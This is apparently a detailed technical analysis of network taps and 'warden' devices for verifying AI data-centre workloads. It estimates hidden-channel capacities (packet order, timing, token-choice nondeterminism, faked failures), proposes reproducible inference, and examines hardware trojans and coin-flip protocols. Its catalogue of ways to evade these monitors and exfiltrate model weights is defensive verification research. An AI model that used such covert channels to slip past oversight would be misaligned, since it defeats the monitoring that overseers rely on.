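| Order of packets from different connections | At most 11 million bits per window | At most 1.1 billion per 100-gigabit link | Let the warden set the order |
| Wording of the model's answers | 0.1 bit per token | 40 million for 200,000 chips | Make the answers exactly reproducible |
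| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | About 0.01 for 200,000 chips | Monitor the failure rate |

A 100-gigabit link can carry a billion bits in 10 milliseconds, enough for 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. If the prover can send any number of packets up to that limit in each 10-millisecond window, its choice of number conveys log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits. With 100 windows a second, the total is about 1,900 bits a second. This is a worst case, because a prover that used the whole range would leave the link half empty on average. A longer window would reduce the rate further, to about 230 bits a second at 100 milliseconds, but every packet would wait longer.

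Packet order could carry far more. If all 625,000 packets belonged to different connections, they could leave in 625,000! different orders, and choosing one would convey about 11 million bits. Real traffic has several packets per connection, which lowers the total. Most earlier research ignored this channel because it assumed an attacker with a single connection, whereas a prover controls all the connections leaving its data centre.

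In Cankaya's earlier account, the warden released packets in the order they arrived, which would have let these messages through. In the June 2026 version, the warden puts the connections in its own order and sends the same number of packets from each one in every window. The prover can then signal only by opening and closing connections. The paper says this should carry much less information but does not give an estimate.

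The paper doesn't discuss the extra traffic or delay caused by sending a fixed number of packets in each window. If an answer produces one packet every 30 milliseconds and the window is 10 milliseconds long, two windows out of three have nothing to send. The warden could fill them with dummy packets, which would triple the number of packets, or use a longer window, which would add delay. *NetShaper*, a system that hides the sizes and timing of packets, lets its operator choose a balance between privacy, bandwidth and delay, and a warden's designers would face a similar choice.

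The estimate for faked failures uses the failure rate from Meta's training run on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 96 a day among 200,000 chips. If each failure cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the position of the cut can encode log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits, for a total of 1,248 bits a day.

The paper's worst-case estimate could be too low, because it counts only hardware failures, and software errors can also cut off answers. If a service handled 10,000 requests a second and one answer in a thousand stopped early, ten cuts a second at 13 bits each would carry 130 bits a second, about 9,000 times the paper's estimate. The verifier and the prover would therefore need to agree in advance on how many errors of all kinds are normal. Cankaya and colleagues suggest watching the hashed records for suspicious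 failure rates. The warden could also interrupt some answers at random so that a deliberate cut would look like any other, but users would then lose answers even when the service was working properly.

The TCP receive window, a header field that tells the other side how much data the machine can accept, may also belong on the list. NetWarden reduced the field's hidden capacity from 16 bits per packet to 2, but could not eliminate it. The June 2026 paper does not mention this field. With one token per packet, 2 bits per packet would be twenty times the hidden capacity of the wording. A warden could probably close this channel by running a separate connection to each side and choosing its own window values, but it would then have to store data and resend lost packets.

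Ordinary message contents can hide information too, since the warden does not rewrite them. A chip's temperature or a very precise timestamp is hard for anyone else to check, so its last digits could carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues rely on rules about what may leave the building to limit this, and suggest rigid formats, summaries in place of detailed readings, and fewer status messages. Because the tap hashes the messages, an inspector can later check whether the prover followed the rules.

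### Why the model's answers matter most

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one using random numbers. A replay that uses the same random numbers nearly always draws the same token. But sometimes two tokens are so close that a rounding difference between chips determines which one is drawn. A fair replay check has to accept either, so the prover can choose between them.

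Cankaya and colleagues take the size of that choice from a 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues, who tested the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a freely chosen token could carry log₂(151,936), or about 17 bits. With replay checks, less than 0.5% of this remained available for hidden messages, or about 0.09 bits per token, which Cankaya and colleagues round to 0.1 in their June 2026 paper.

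A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, produces 400 million tokens a second in total. If each token carries 0.1 bit of hidden data, the cluster could send out 40 megabits of hidden data a second. At that rate, sending out one terabyte of model weights would take 2.3 days, which agrees with the paper's "under 3 days". Without replay checks, it would take about 20 minutes.

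The calculation assumes that all the chips are answering users at full speed, and that the prover controls every answer and can collect the hidden bits from all of them. It also applies a rate measured on one model to the whole cluster. A real attack would probably achieve less.

Even so, the capacity is large compared with what a secret workload needs. Cankaya's research note assumes that a secret token takes 16 to 32 bits to send. At 0.1 bit per declared token, the prover could secretly send one token for every 160 to 320 declared ones, or 0.3 to 0.6% of the cluster's output. This share is the same for a cluster of any size, so with 100,000 chips it equals the output of 300 to 600 of them. More random challenges would not help, because the replay check accepts these answers as honest.

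The wording of answers carries so much more than the other channels partly because the warden does not alter it. The warden cannot determine which words an answer should contain, and changing them would change the product that customers pay for. The prover also has far more chances to signal through wording, with 400 million tokens a second compared with 100 timing windows a second per link and 96 hardware failures a day. The wording is the largest remaining channel only if the warden also controls packet order, which could otherwise carry more.

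### Why the April estimate was so much lower

Two months before the June 2026 paper, Cankaya estimated in a research note that a well-designed tap at the edge would leave only about 100 bits a second for hidden messages. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take roughly 2,500 years. The June paper's figure of 40 megabits a second is 400,000 times higher.

Cluster size explains little of this. The note assumes 100,000 chips that produce 100 million tokens a second, a quarter of the output in the June example. At 0.1 bit per token, that smaller cluster still gives 10 megabits a second, or 100,000 times the note's estimate.

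The rest of the gap probably comes from how the model's answers are treated. At 100 million tokens a second, 100 bits a second is a millionth of a bit per token, so the April estimate cannot include replay errors at anything like the rate Rinberg and colleagues measured. The note mentions imperfect replay as a possible route for hidden messages. But its argument about capacity assumes that the verifier can work out what the answers should have been, and focuses on information that nobody can reproduce, such as temperatures and timestamps.

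The April estimate also holds only if the warden strictly controls everything else. Packet counts alone could carry 1,900 bits a second on one link if the warden did not fix them. The note assumes 10,000 requests a second, so 100 bits a second allows one hidden bit per hundred requests.

The two estimates describe different systems. About 100 bits a second might remain if replay were exact and the warden removed nearly all other free choices, while tens of megabits might remain with the replay checks that Rinberg and colleagues tested. Neither number comes from measurements of a working tap. Cankaya calls his figures "informed guesses at best", and he had no data on the actual traffic crossing the edge of an AI data centre.

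### Making the answers reproducible

If replay gave exactly the same tokens every time, the verifier could reject any difference, and the prover could no longer choose between close candidates. Cankaya and colleagues report that this is already possible under fixed conditions. They cite experiments by Cankaya and by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which many fast inference systems gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chips, the low-level software and the number of requests processed together stayed the same.

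The number of requests in a live service changes from moment to moment, so it is difficult to keep constant. According to the June 2026 paper, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in April 2026 for its V4 model that gives the same result however the requests are grouped. The paper calls the loss of speed "supposedly minimal". This is the best evidence so far that a large commercial service could work this way, though it comes from one developer's report on its own system.

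For each answer, the prover would also have to log which requests the chips processed together, which software versions they ran, how the model was divided among the chips, and the seeds from which the software generated its random numbers. Software like DeepSeek's would make the grouping of requests irrelevant, so the verifier would not have to check it. If the prover could choose the seeds freely, it could use them to influence the wording of its answers, so the parties would probably have to generate the seeds jointly, as they do the random numbers for the headers.

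The verifier then needs something to replay the work on. It could use chips identical to the prover's, which it would not need to trust as long as taps controlled everything going in and out. Alternatively, it could write software that imitates the prover's chips exactly, including their rounding errors. Researchers have built such models of individual arithmetic units in Nvidia chips, but modelling a whole inference system is a much larger job.

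Replay can be useful without becoming perfect. Sending out 0.1% of the cluster's output would require a hidden capacity of 0.016 to 0.032 bits per token, and a three- to sixfold reduction would bring the hidden capacity down to that level. Reaching the April estimate would require a reduction of about 100,000-fold.

Cankaya and colleagues also propose a way to remove the choice without exact replay. The cluster would send the warden its 50 or so most likely candidates for each token, and the warden would add a little noise, pick one and send it back. The noise would mask rounding differences. The researchers estimate that this would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds.

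That estimate seems to assume that these messages skip the warden's timing buffer. The model can't start on the next token until it has the last one, so a 10-millisecond wait per token would slow every answer by at least a third. The messages would also amount to about 400 kilobytes a second per chip, roughly as much as the answers. And a device meant to monitor the traffic would help generate the answers, which an operator might resist more than the delay.

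### Traffic coming in

None of these defences limits what the prover can send into the data centre. The warden cleans the headers of incoming packets, but this makes little difference because a prompt can contain any text and users can upload pictures and files. Instructions for a secret workload could arrive inside an ordinary-looking request.

A warden could in principle rephrase prompts or add faint noise to pictures. Cankaya and colleagues leave this for future research because it could make the service worse. For example, a programmer who pastes in code needs the model to receive exactly that code.

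The prover can send instructions in freely, so the remaining outbound capacity matters more. Even the slowest channel in the table could carry a result of a few hundred bits within a day, so the verifier still needs a check on the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest one that uses a tap's ability to send data as well as copy it. The tap would upload known data, such as random numbers or the declared model's weights, then confirm that this data fills most of the cluster's memory. That would leave little room for an undeclared model during the check.

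### What the warden costs in delay and outages

A model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce one token, according to Cankaya's research note. A 10-millisecond buffer delays the whole answer by 10 milliseconds but does not slow the pace at which tokens arrive. If the warden buffers traffic in both directions, an answer of 500 tokens at 30 milliseconds each takes 15.02 seconds instead of 15. An AI agent that makes a hundred calls to outside services, one after another, would lose about two seconds.

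Large file transfers are affected more, because TCP sends data more slowly when acknowledgements take longer to return. Xing and colleagues found that their timing defence alone cut the average sending rate by 25%. They recovered nearly all of the lost speed by having the warden acknowledge packets early on the receiver's behalf. The warden then had to keep copies of the packets in case any were lost on the way to the receiver.

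An outage is a bigger risk than delay, because an active tap that fails takes down the link. Cankaya gives the example of a 256-chip unit that produces 50 billion tokens a day. At $2 per million tokens, an outage would cost $100,000 a day. But the same note lists the unit's throughput as 385,000 tokens a second, which is only about 33 billion a day. At that rate, the loss would be about $67,000 a day, or $2,800 an hour.

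By the same calculation, a complete outage at a data centre with 200,000 chips would cost about $2.2 million an hour. Cankaya estimates that the hardware for such a site's edge taps would cost $885,000, which is less than the cost of a 25-minute outage. The outage cost is an upper limit, since it would be lower if some chips were idle or the operator could send its users to another site. Even so, spare wardens seem worth buying.

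Spare wardens are harder to arrange than spare cables because a replacement needs an up-to-date copy of the translation tables. Without one, every open connection will break when the replacement takes over. A bypass that joins the two sides of the link whenever the warden fails would be simpler, but traffic would then leave the building with its headers and timing unchanged. A prover could then send hidden messages by waiting for a breakdown or causing one.

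## What each party must trust in each kind of tap

If the warden breaks, a bypass keeps the prover's service running but lets through traffic the verifier can't verify, so the prover wants a broken warden to pass traffic and the verifier wants it to block it. Even while the equipment works, the prover's secrets and customers are at risk, and the verifier may miss part of the traffic without noticing.

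The table covers the worst case for each party, in which the other party built the tap's electronics or secretly tampered with the installation. Integrity means data arrives unaltered, and completeness means the record contains everything it should and nothing false.

| Risk | Passive tap, prover | Passive tap, verifier | Active tap, prover | Active tap, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Processor leaks plaintext, or verifier guesses short messages | Prover extracts the tap's signing key | Warden writes secrets into live traffic | Prover learns the verifier's random numbers early |
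| Integrity of the traffic | Very low risk if an isolator blocks returning light | Prover feeds the monitor a false copy | Edited messages and poisoned training data | Warden hides the prover's messages in header fields |
| Availability | Lost light breaks weak links | Recording stops while traffic continues | Verifier cuts off the service | Prover causes a breakdown to open the bypass |
| Completeness of the evidence | False hashes make an honest prover look guilty | Hidden signals and untapped cables | Warden changes data before hashing it | Warden forwards packets without hashing them |

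### The prover and a passive tap

A passive tap can't edit the prover's traffic, but its processor must read the traffic to hash it. If the tap sits behind the gateway that decrypts incoming data, that traffic includes users' prompts, the model's answers and any files that staff transfer. The prover must trust that only the agreed hashes leave the processor.

According to Cankaya's research note, a dishonest verifier would have to plant a backdoor that survives inspection, or mix tampered taps in with good ones before installation. The taps would then have to send stolen data out in what looks like a normal stream of hashes. The prover can catch false hashes by computing the same hashes from its own data. But even correct hashes can carry a message in their order or timing, or in which stretches of traffic the tap hashes. Cankaya therefore proposes sending the hashes in a fixed order at fixed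 intervals. In his system overview, he also leaves timestamps out of the tap's output, because their last digits could hide data. Instead, both parties record when the hashes arrive.

If the tap sends hashes straight to the verifier, the prover can discover a false hash only after it has been sent. A 256-bit hash is the same length as many encryption keys, so if such a key ever crossed the link, the tap could send it to the verifier in place of a single hash. A verifier that already had a copy of the encrypted data could then decrypt it and blame the false hash on a malfunction.

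The system overview counts one leaked bit for each deliberate fault and proposes that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate. That count suits a device that releases nothing when its result looks wrong. The prover would probably want to check each hash before releasing it.

Encrypting the traffic inside the data centre would keep plaintext away from the tap. Cankaya and colleagues allow for this: the prover stores the keys and gives them to the closed facility for audits. However, a prover that chooses its own keys could hide messages in them. They suggest the two parties might generate the keys jointly, but in an ordinary coin-flip protocol the verifier's device would also learn the keys, so the encryption would no longer hide anything from the verifier's equipment.

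A wrong hash from the tap can also make an honest prover appear to have cheated, because the prover has no data that matches it. The tap might send a wrong hash on purpose or because of an uncorrected bit error. The physical risks, from returning light and from signal loss in the splitter, are smaller, and neither lets the verifier rewrite a message.

### Guessing short messages

Even when a tap works as agreed, the verifier can guess a short message by hashing the candidates. Cankaya and colleagues assume a chip that hashes at Bitcoin-mining speed, computing 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a 30-day month.

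If each token has *V* plausible values, there are *V*^*n* possible messages of *n* tokens. The longest message the chip can search completely in a month is therefore

*n* = log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(*V*).

For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the limit is 20.7 / 5.3, or about 3.9 tokens. The chip could try every three-token message and about a third of the four-token ones. For plausible text, the limit is about seven tokens, assuming that only 1,000 continuations make sense at each step.

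The table extends the calculation to more predictable text.

| Plausible continuations per token | Limit with one chip (tokens) | Limit with 1,000 chips (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 23.7 |

Hardware speed makes little difference. Cankaya and colleagues expect a real attacker to be 10 to 100 times slower than a Bitcoin chip, because the messages are longer than the chip's input. Even a hundredfold slowdown would lower the seven-token limit to about six.

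The number of plausible continuations matters far more, and it makes their recommended minimum of ten tokens per message seem barely sufficient. One chip would need about 160 million years to try every ten-token message if each token had 1,000 plausible continuations, but only six days if each had 100. A verifier could use its own language model to rank the likely continuations, and there may be very few in computer code or a standard refusal.

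The other remedy, hashing about 100 packets together, is much safer. Even if each packet held one token, with only ten plausible continuations for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to search. But this gives the closed facility more work. If the 100 packets come from 100 different answers, the facility has to replay part of each answer to check a single hash.

Longer blocks don't help when the verifier already knows the contents. If the prover downloads a public dataset over an otherwise quiet link, the verifier could hash the same files in advance, try the possible block boundaries, and find out which dataset the prover is using. The prover could prevent this by including a secret random number in each block, but the tap would need another input and the prover would have to keep the numbers for audits.

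### What an active tap adds for the prover

With an active tap, the prover can reach its own chips only through a machine that may be working for the verifier. Cankaya asks in a research note how the prover would know that the tap changes only the timing of its messages, not their content. Internet encryption doesn't resolve this question, because the Secure Gateway Device sits where the traffic is already readable.

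The warden could do serious damage by editing a single command. If an administrator orders the deletion of an old copy of a model, for example, the warden could change the file name to that of the current one. The warden could also poison training data, which would be harder to notice. If the data centre downloads text through the warden, the warden could replace a small share of the documents, and the resulting model might pass its tests but behave badly in situations the verifier had chosen.

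The prover could sign training files before they enter and check the signatures inside. The verifier would lose little by allowing this, since the design doesn't limit what the prover can send in. But ordinary customers don't sign prompts, so the warden could still alter those prompts.

An active tap also adds a way to leak the prover's secrets. If one of the prover's customers works for the verifier, the warden could write secrets into the answers that customer receives. The hashes might look normal if the warden made the change after hashing. To catch this, the prover would have to compare the traffic on both sides of the warden.

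The verifier could also cut off the service during a political dispute. It might prefer to drop a small share of the packets, which would slow the service and look like an ordinary fault. If the warden changed a byte before hashing an answer, the prover's archive would fail the audit even though the prover had declared everything correctly.

### What can go wrong for the verifier

One of the few secrets the verifier keeps in the building is the key a tap uses to sign its hashes. A prover that extracted the key could disconnect the tap and sign hashes of invented traffic.

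It could also leave the tap alone and cut the fibre that feeds it. A hidden laser would then send the tap false traffic generated by the declared model, while the real link carried something else. Replay would not detect the substitution, so the verifier would need guards, cameras or cable inspections.

Turning off the monitoring equipment is a less promising way for a prover to cheat, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. Cankaya's system overview points out that disabling the equipment is not enough, and that a prover must also make it produce plausible false records. Still, live traffic continues when a passive tap loses power, so a prover could send out a secret result while the tap is off and report a power failure. The verifier could require the link to go down whenever recording stops, but then a fault in the tap would interrupt the prover's service.

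Even an honest passive tap lets through hidden signals in timing, light and header fields. An active warden removes many of them, but only if the prover doesn't control it. A prover-controlled warden could fill the header fields with encrypted messages, which would look like the random numbers that belong there. It could also forward some packets without hashing them.

Jointly generated random numbers prevent the first of these tricks only if each party commits to its number before learning the other's. Suppose the device combines the two numbers by XOR, which gives 1 wherever their bits differ and 0 wherever they match. If the prover wants to send 1011 and learns early that the verifier chose 0110, it can submit 1101 to make the combined number 1011.

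### Why a jointly trusted chip is hard to build

If both parties could be certain what a chip does, most of the risks in the table would disappear. Cankaya's system overview still advises researchers to make this goal a low priority. Under its rules, a party never trusts a chip made or assembled abroad, even after inspecting it.

A chip's supply chain involves many companies. The designer may buy circuit blocks from other firms and usually pays an outside factory to make the chip. For the resulting risks, Cankaya and colleagues rely on *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), which found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. The attacks they cite from it include malicious functions in purchased circuit blocks, altered dopants, and a different piece of silicon inside the finished package. Software updates cannot remove any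 of these once the chip is in use.

Dopants are small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how transistors behave. A factory that alters them can change what a circuit does without adding parts or moving wires. This is one kind of hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip. Cankaya calls such trojans nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) are slightly more optimistic in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, noting that some microscopy methods can reveal dopants, but they expect imaging a whole chip this way to be expensive and difficult.

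Their own experiment suggests that an attacker may not need to alter the dopants. Designers build chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation. The researchers examined published electron-microscope images of four chips, made with processes ranging from 90 to 28 nanometres, and compared the positions of the vertical connections inside cells of the same width.

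In all four chips, they found pairs of cells that looked almost or exactly the same but had different functions. Most pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres. They designed a backdoor for a small processor called Ibex by swapping such cells. It would give an attacker privileged access and would not show up in images of this kind. One person with access to the design files being sent to production could make the swap.

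Dorschel and colleagues also propose a defence in which designers identify the look-alike cells in advance and leave them out of the chip, with little effect on its size or speed. But they considered only attackers who swap standard cells. They say no practical defence is feasible against a factory free to change anything. Rival states must consider that case because a government might control the factory.

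Another limit is that inspectors can check only a sample, because high-resolution imaging normally destroys the chip. Cankaya estimates that the edge taps of a 200,000-chip data centre would need about 150 FPGAs. If one of them is doctored and inspectors destroy 15 at random, they have a 10% chance of finding it, even if imaging reveals every trojan. Sampling works much better against an attacker who needs to doctor many devices.

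### Electronics for inspecting warheads

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. An inspector wants proof that an object is a real warhead, but measuring it can reveal secret design information, as *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* (2017) explains. One proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and reveals only whether the object passed. The owner must trust that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must trust that nobody has rigged it to pass a fake.

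Inspectors have used much simpler equipment in practice. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed only basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The parties tested the counters against a known radiation source, which showed that the counters worked but could not rule out additional functions.

In an earlier post, Cankaya wrote that three decades of attempts to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear verification had failed. His system overview adds an exception for "extremely minimal" chips. This exception matters for taps because a hashing circuit is fairly simple, although the receiver that feeds it is not. The overview also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

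FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes Kemp and colleagues, who propose protecting warhead data with a physical form of hashing that needs no electronics or software. An optical splitter can similarly copy network traffic without electronics, but hashing the copy still requires a processor because glass alone can't compute a standard hash of a fast data stream.

### The case for jointly vetted hardware

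Partial trust in a chip is still possible despite the evidence against perfect trust. Ilhan and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their survey than Cankaya and colleagues do. They recommend combining several safeguards and applying the strictest ones to the chips whose failure would do the most harm. Neutral organisations could carry out the checks using methods that protect manufacturers' secrets.

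A treaty tap would be a good candidate for the strictest checks, because its digital logic is small. With an open design, both parties could study the whole circuit and perhaps prove mathematically that it meets its specification. According to Cankaya's research note, engineers have already produced formally verified cryptographic hardware.

Another advantage of FPGAs is that the customer loads the circuit after manufacture, so a factory that doesn't know where the hashing circuit will be can't easily aim a trojan at it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is incomplete because some parts, such as the input and output connections, have fixed positions. There is also a risk at the loading step, since anyone who can load the approved circuit can load a different one. Both parties would therefore want to witness the loading and check the result.

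A party that has vetted the FPGA must still trust the signal processor that turns light into bits. According to Cankaya's system overview, securing such a processor to the standard of even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure.

The closest precedent is the SDoT network card from Infodas, developed in Germany for classified networks. According to Cankaya's research note, the card contains an FPGA that a secure facility configures after manufacture to defend against trojans. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified up to SECRET, which shows that a government will trust a configurable chip with important secrets. However, it was not built to serve two hostile parties at once.

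### Whether a rival would accept the certificate

The approval is good evidence that German experts consider the card safe from Germany's adversaries. A Chinese operator would worry instead that Germany or one of its allies could have added a backdoor. The secure facility that protects the card from foreign interference would be a convenient place to add one. An American operator would have the same reason to doubt a card certified in China.

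If the certifying state uses a device on its own networks, that should give its rival some reason to trust the device, since a backdoor might expose the certifying state's secrets too. But that state could supply its rival with a different version. The rival could guard against this by picking its devices at random from stock meant for the certifying state's own use. Even then, every unit could contain a backdoor that only its maker knew how to open.

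A chip used by the military may still contain a backdoor. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) cites a 2012 paper by Skorobogatov and Woods that reported one in a military chip. Governments also find it hard to establish whether they can trust their own suppliers. A working group of the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, studied how to make commercial chip production trustworthy enough for sensitive American programmes, and recommended a new review process for selected military chips.

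A joint certificate would be more persuasive if experts from both sides took part in design, manufacture and inspection. Neutral inspectors could help, but each government would have to believe that the other had not recruited them, and the inspectors would need access to some of the chip industry's most closely guarded information. This work is at an early stage. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, the lab expects to publish its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026.

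Many countries can't rely only on domestic chips, because they can't make a suitable FPGA or signal processor. Cankaya's system overview also suggests building each tap from several simple devices with different supply chains and comparing their hashes. A jointly vetted chip could be one of those devices. It could be useful without being perfect, since a false hash from one device wouldn't match the other devices' hashes unless an attacker had compromised those devices too.

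## Using passive taps to check an active one

Comparing the outputs of devices that different parties trust can also make a single tap safer. In the Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, neither party would be willing to rely on both the active warden and the hash processor. In an arrangement Cankaya calls "watching the watchers", optical splitters therefore copy both components' outputs, and each party checks the copies with its own electronics.

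### One packet's way out

Suppose a packet is carrying part of a chatbot's answer out of the data centre. It reaches the device unencrypted, because the internet gateway that will encrypt it is further along the route.

The warden first rewrites the header. It shifts the sequence number by the random amount it selected when the connection opened, restores the user's real port number and sets any padding to zero. Each party has its own number-generating device, which receives a copy of the outgoing packets through a splitter. Both devices have the random numbers the warden should use, in the right order, so either would detect a wrong one. A wrong number could mean the warden is faulty or someone is using the field to send a message.

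A device that sees only the outgoing packets can't tell what they contained before the warden handled them. Cankaya describes an enhanced version with splitters on both sides of the warden. Each party's device could then repeat the warden's work using the same input and random numbers, and compare the results bit by bit. This would also reveal changes to the contents.

The warden then holds the packet until the end of a 10-millisecond window and sends it out on a fixed schedule. This step is harder to check exactly. On a full 100-gigabit link, a 200-byte packet arrives every 16 nanoseconds. If an observer's clock differs from the warden's by 100 nanoseconds, the two may assign about six packets to different windows. The observer would have to accept any of seven cut-off points, and a tampered warden could choose among them to send up to 2.8 bits per window, or about 280 bits a second.

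Next, the hash processor computes one hash for a group of packets and sends it towards the verifier on a separate fibre. On the way, the hash passes through a re-timer, a device that forwards hashes at fixed times.

| Step | Component | Who controls it | Who observes it | What a mismatch would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating random numbers | Two coin-flip devices | One belongs to each party | Each device checks the other | A party changed its number or refused to reveal it |
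| Rewriting headers | Active warden | Neither party has to trust it | Both parties' devices | A wrong header value or, with splitters on both sides, edited contents |
| Re-timing packets | Active warden | Neither party has to trust it | Both parties' devices | Packets delayed, dropped or out of order |
| Hashing | Hash processor | Verifier | Prover, by recomputing the hash | A false hash or extra data |
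| Re-timing hashes | Re-timer on the hash link | Prover | Verifier's hash processor | A hash changed, delayed or dropped |

### Random numbers that neither party chose

Giving a header field a fixed value is the simplest way to stop a sender from hiding messages in it. The warden does this with padding, but a fixed starting sequence number would be dangerous. A computer accepts a packet as part of a TCP connection if the addresses, port numbers and sequence number fit, so an attacker who can predict them can insert data into someone else's connection. Cankaya notes that early versions of TCP had this weakness, which is why modern versions start from a random number.

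Using a secret formula to generate the numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody would have to know the formula. The verifier could interfere with the prover's connections if it could predict the numbers, and the prover could use them to communicate with its chips if it chose them.

The coin-flip protocol solves this by having each party contribute a number and commit to it before seeing the other's. Here is an example with four bits:

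1. The prover's device picks 1001 and the verifier's device picks 1100.
2. Each device adds a long random string to its number, hashes the result and sends the other device the hash.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each device reveals its number and its random string. The other device hashes them again to confirm that they match the commitment.
4. Both devices combine the two numbers with XOR:

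1001 XOR 1100 = 0101.

The warden uses 0101. Picking 1001 to get a particular result would not have helped the prover, because each of the verifier's 16 possible numbers gives a different result. The result is therefore random as long as one party picks at random and both finish the protocol.

The long random string matters because there are only 16 four-bit numbers. Without the string, the verifier could hash all 16 and find the prover's number before committing to its own.

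The devices also need protection against a prover that copies the verifier's commitment. The prover could wait for the verifier's hash and send it back as its own. After the verifier revealed its number and string, the prover would repeat them, and the XOR of the two identical numbers would always be 0000. Including each party's name in the data it hashes prevents this. Cankaya and colleagues describe the protocol only in outline and mention neither precaution, but both are easy to add.

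### What a party gains by quitting

One party has to reveal its number first. If the verifier goes first, the prover's device can work out the result before revealing its own number. If the result is bad for the prover, the device can stop and falsely report a fault.

Suppose the parties are flipping for one bit, the prover wants a 1, and they start again after any failure. The first attempt gives a 1 half the time. If the prover quits when the first attempt gives a 0, the second attempt gives a 1 in half of those cases, so its chance of getting a 1 rises from 50% to 75%.

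Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can eliminate this advantage. More rounds of messages can reduce it, but with *r* rounds one party can always shift the odds by an amount on the order of 1/*r*. Cankaya and colleagues define a coin-flip protocol as one whose result neither party can bias alone, but they don't discuss what happens when one party quits. A protocol can meet their definition only if both parties always finish.

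Quitting is a poor way to send hidden messages, though. A party that quits *a* times can choose among *a* + 1 random results, which conveys at most

log₂(*a* + 1) bits.

Quitting once conveys at most one bit, and getting ten particular bits would take about a thousand attempts. By comparison, a sender that could choose its port numbers freely would convey almost 15 bits with every connection.

Generating the numbers in advance makes quitting even less useful. In the design, the devices produce the numbers in bulk, and the warden uses them strictly in order. Each connection needs about 47 random bits, 15 for a port number and 32 for a starting sequence number. At 1,000 connections a second, a day's supply is about half a gigabyte, so one coin flip could cover the whole day. A party that quit would discard the whole batch, so it could convey only one bit a day, rather than up to one bit per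 connection if each connection had its own flip.

The other party also sees every refusal to reveal. A refusal looks the same as a crash, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. If that limit is low, advance generation and visible failures together work well against the bias Cleve identified.

Neither measure forces a party to keep flipping coins. If the verifier withdrew its device, the warden would eventually run out of numbers and have to refuse new connections or let their original headers through. If the warden held a day's supply, the parties would have a day to settle the dispute before that happened.

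Generating the numbers in advance also creates a new secret to protect, because both devices hold them for up to a day before the warden uses them. The verifier's device must have no way to pass them on, or the verifier could attack the prover's connections after all. The device's position offers some protection, because an internet gateway that handles encryption usually opens its own connections to the servers inside. An attacker on the internet would first have to get past the gateway.

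### How the prover checks the hashes

The hash processor reads the prover's traffic on the verifier's behalf, so the prover needs to know that the processor sends out only correct hashes. A splitter on the hash link gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends. The prover also keeps its own record of the traffic, and it knows how many packets go into each hash because the design is public, so it can compute every hash itself and compare the results with what the processor sent.

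The traffic determines all 256 bits of a correct hash, so the processor cannot hide a message in them. The extra work for the prover is modest. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips sends out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, which one mid-range FPGA could hash.

The two sides must divide the packets into the same groups. If the prover's record misses one packet, every later group will start in the wrong place and its hash will look false. Starting a new group at fixed times, such as the beginning of each second, would limit the damage.

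Comparing bits does not reveal signals hidden in the timing of the hashes or in the light itself. With 100 packets per hash and one token per packet, the same cluster would produce two million hashes a second. The processor could convey one bit per hash by sending each correct hash slightly early or late. At two megabits a second, it could send out a terabyte of model weights in about 46 days.

The prover therefore controls the re-timer on the hash link. Like the warden, the re-timer sends out the bits with its own laser on its own schedule, so the verifier receives the hashes without the original timing or light signal.

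The re-timer could also hold each hash until the prover has checked it. This would still leave a small leak, because a processor can deliberately send a false hash and the verifier will notice that something is missing.

If the verifier can see which hash is missing, each fault leaks more than the one bit that Cankaya's system overview assumes. At two million hashes a second, the processor has about 173 billion hashes a day to choose from, so its choice of which one to omit conveys log₂(173 billion), or about 37 bits. Seven such faults could leak a 256-bit encryption key.

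Releasing the hashes in batches would reduce the leak. If the re-timer sent one batch a minute and withheld any batch that contained a false hash, the processor could choose among only 1,440 batches a day, and a fault would convey about 10 bits. However, the verifier would lose a minute of evidence with each withheld batch, and a dishonest prover could claim to have found a false hash whenever it wanted to hide a minute of traffic. The parties would therefore need to limit withheld batches as well as faults.

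### How the verifier checks the re-timer

The prover controls the re-timer, the last device before the verifier, and could use it to change or drop hashes. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a splitter returns a copy of the re-timer's output to the verifier's hash processor, which compares the copy with what it originally sent.

If the two differ, the processor has to raise an alarm, but its only link to the verifier runs through the prover's re-timer. A separate alarm link would bypass the re-timer but would give the processor a new way to leak secrets. Cankaya's system overview lists a secure alarm channel as an open problem.

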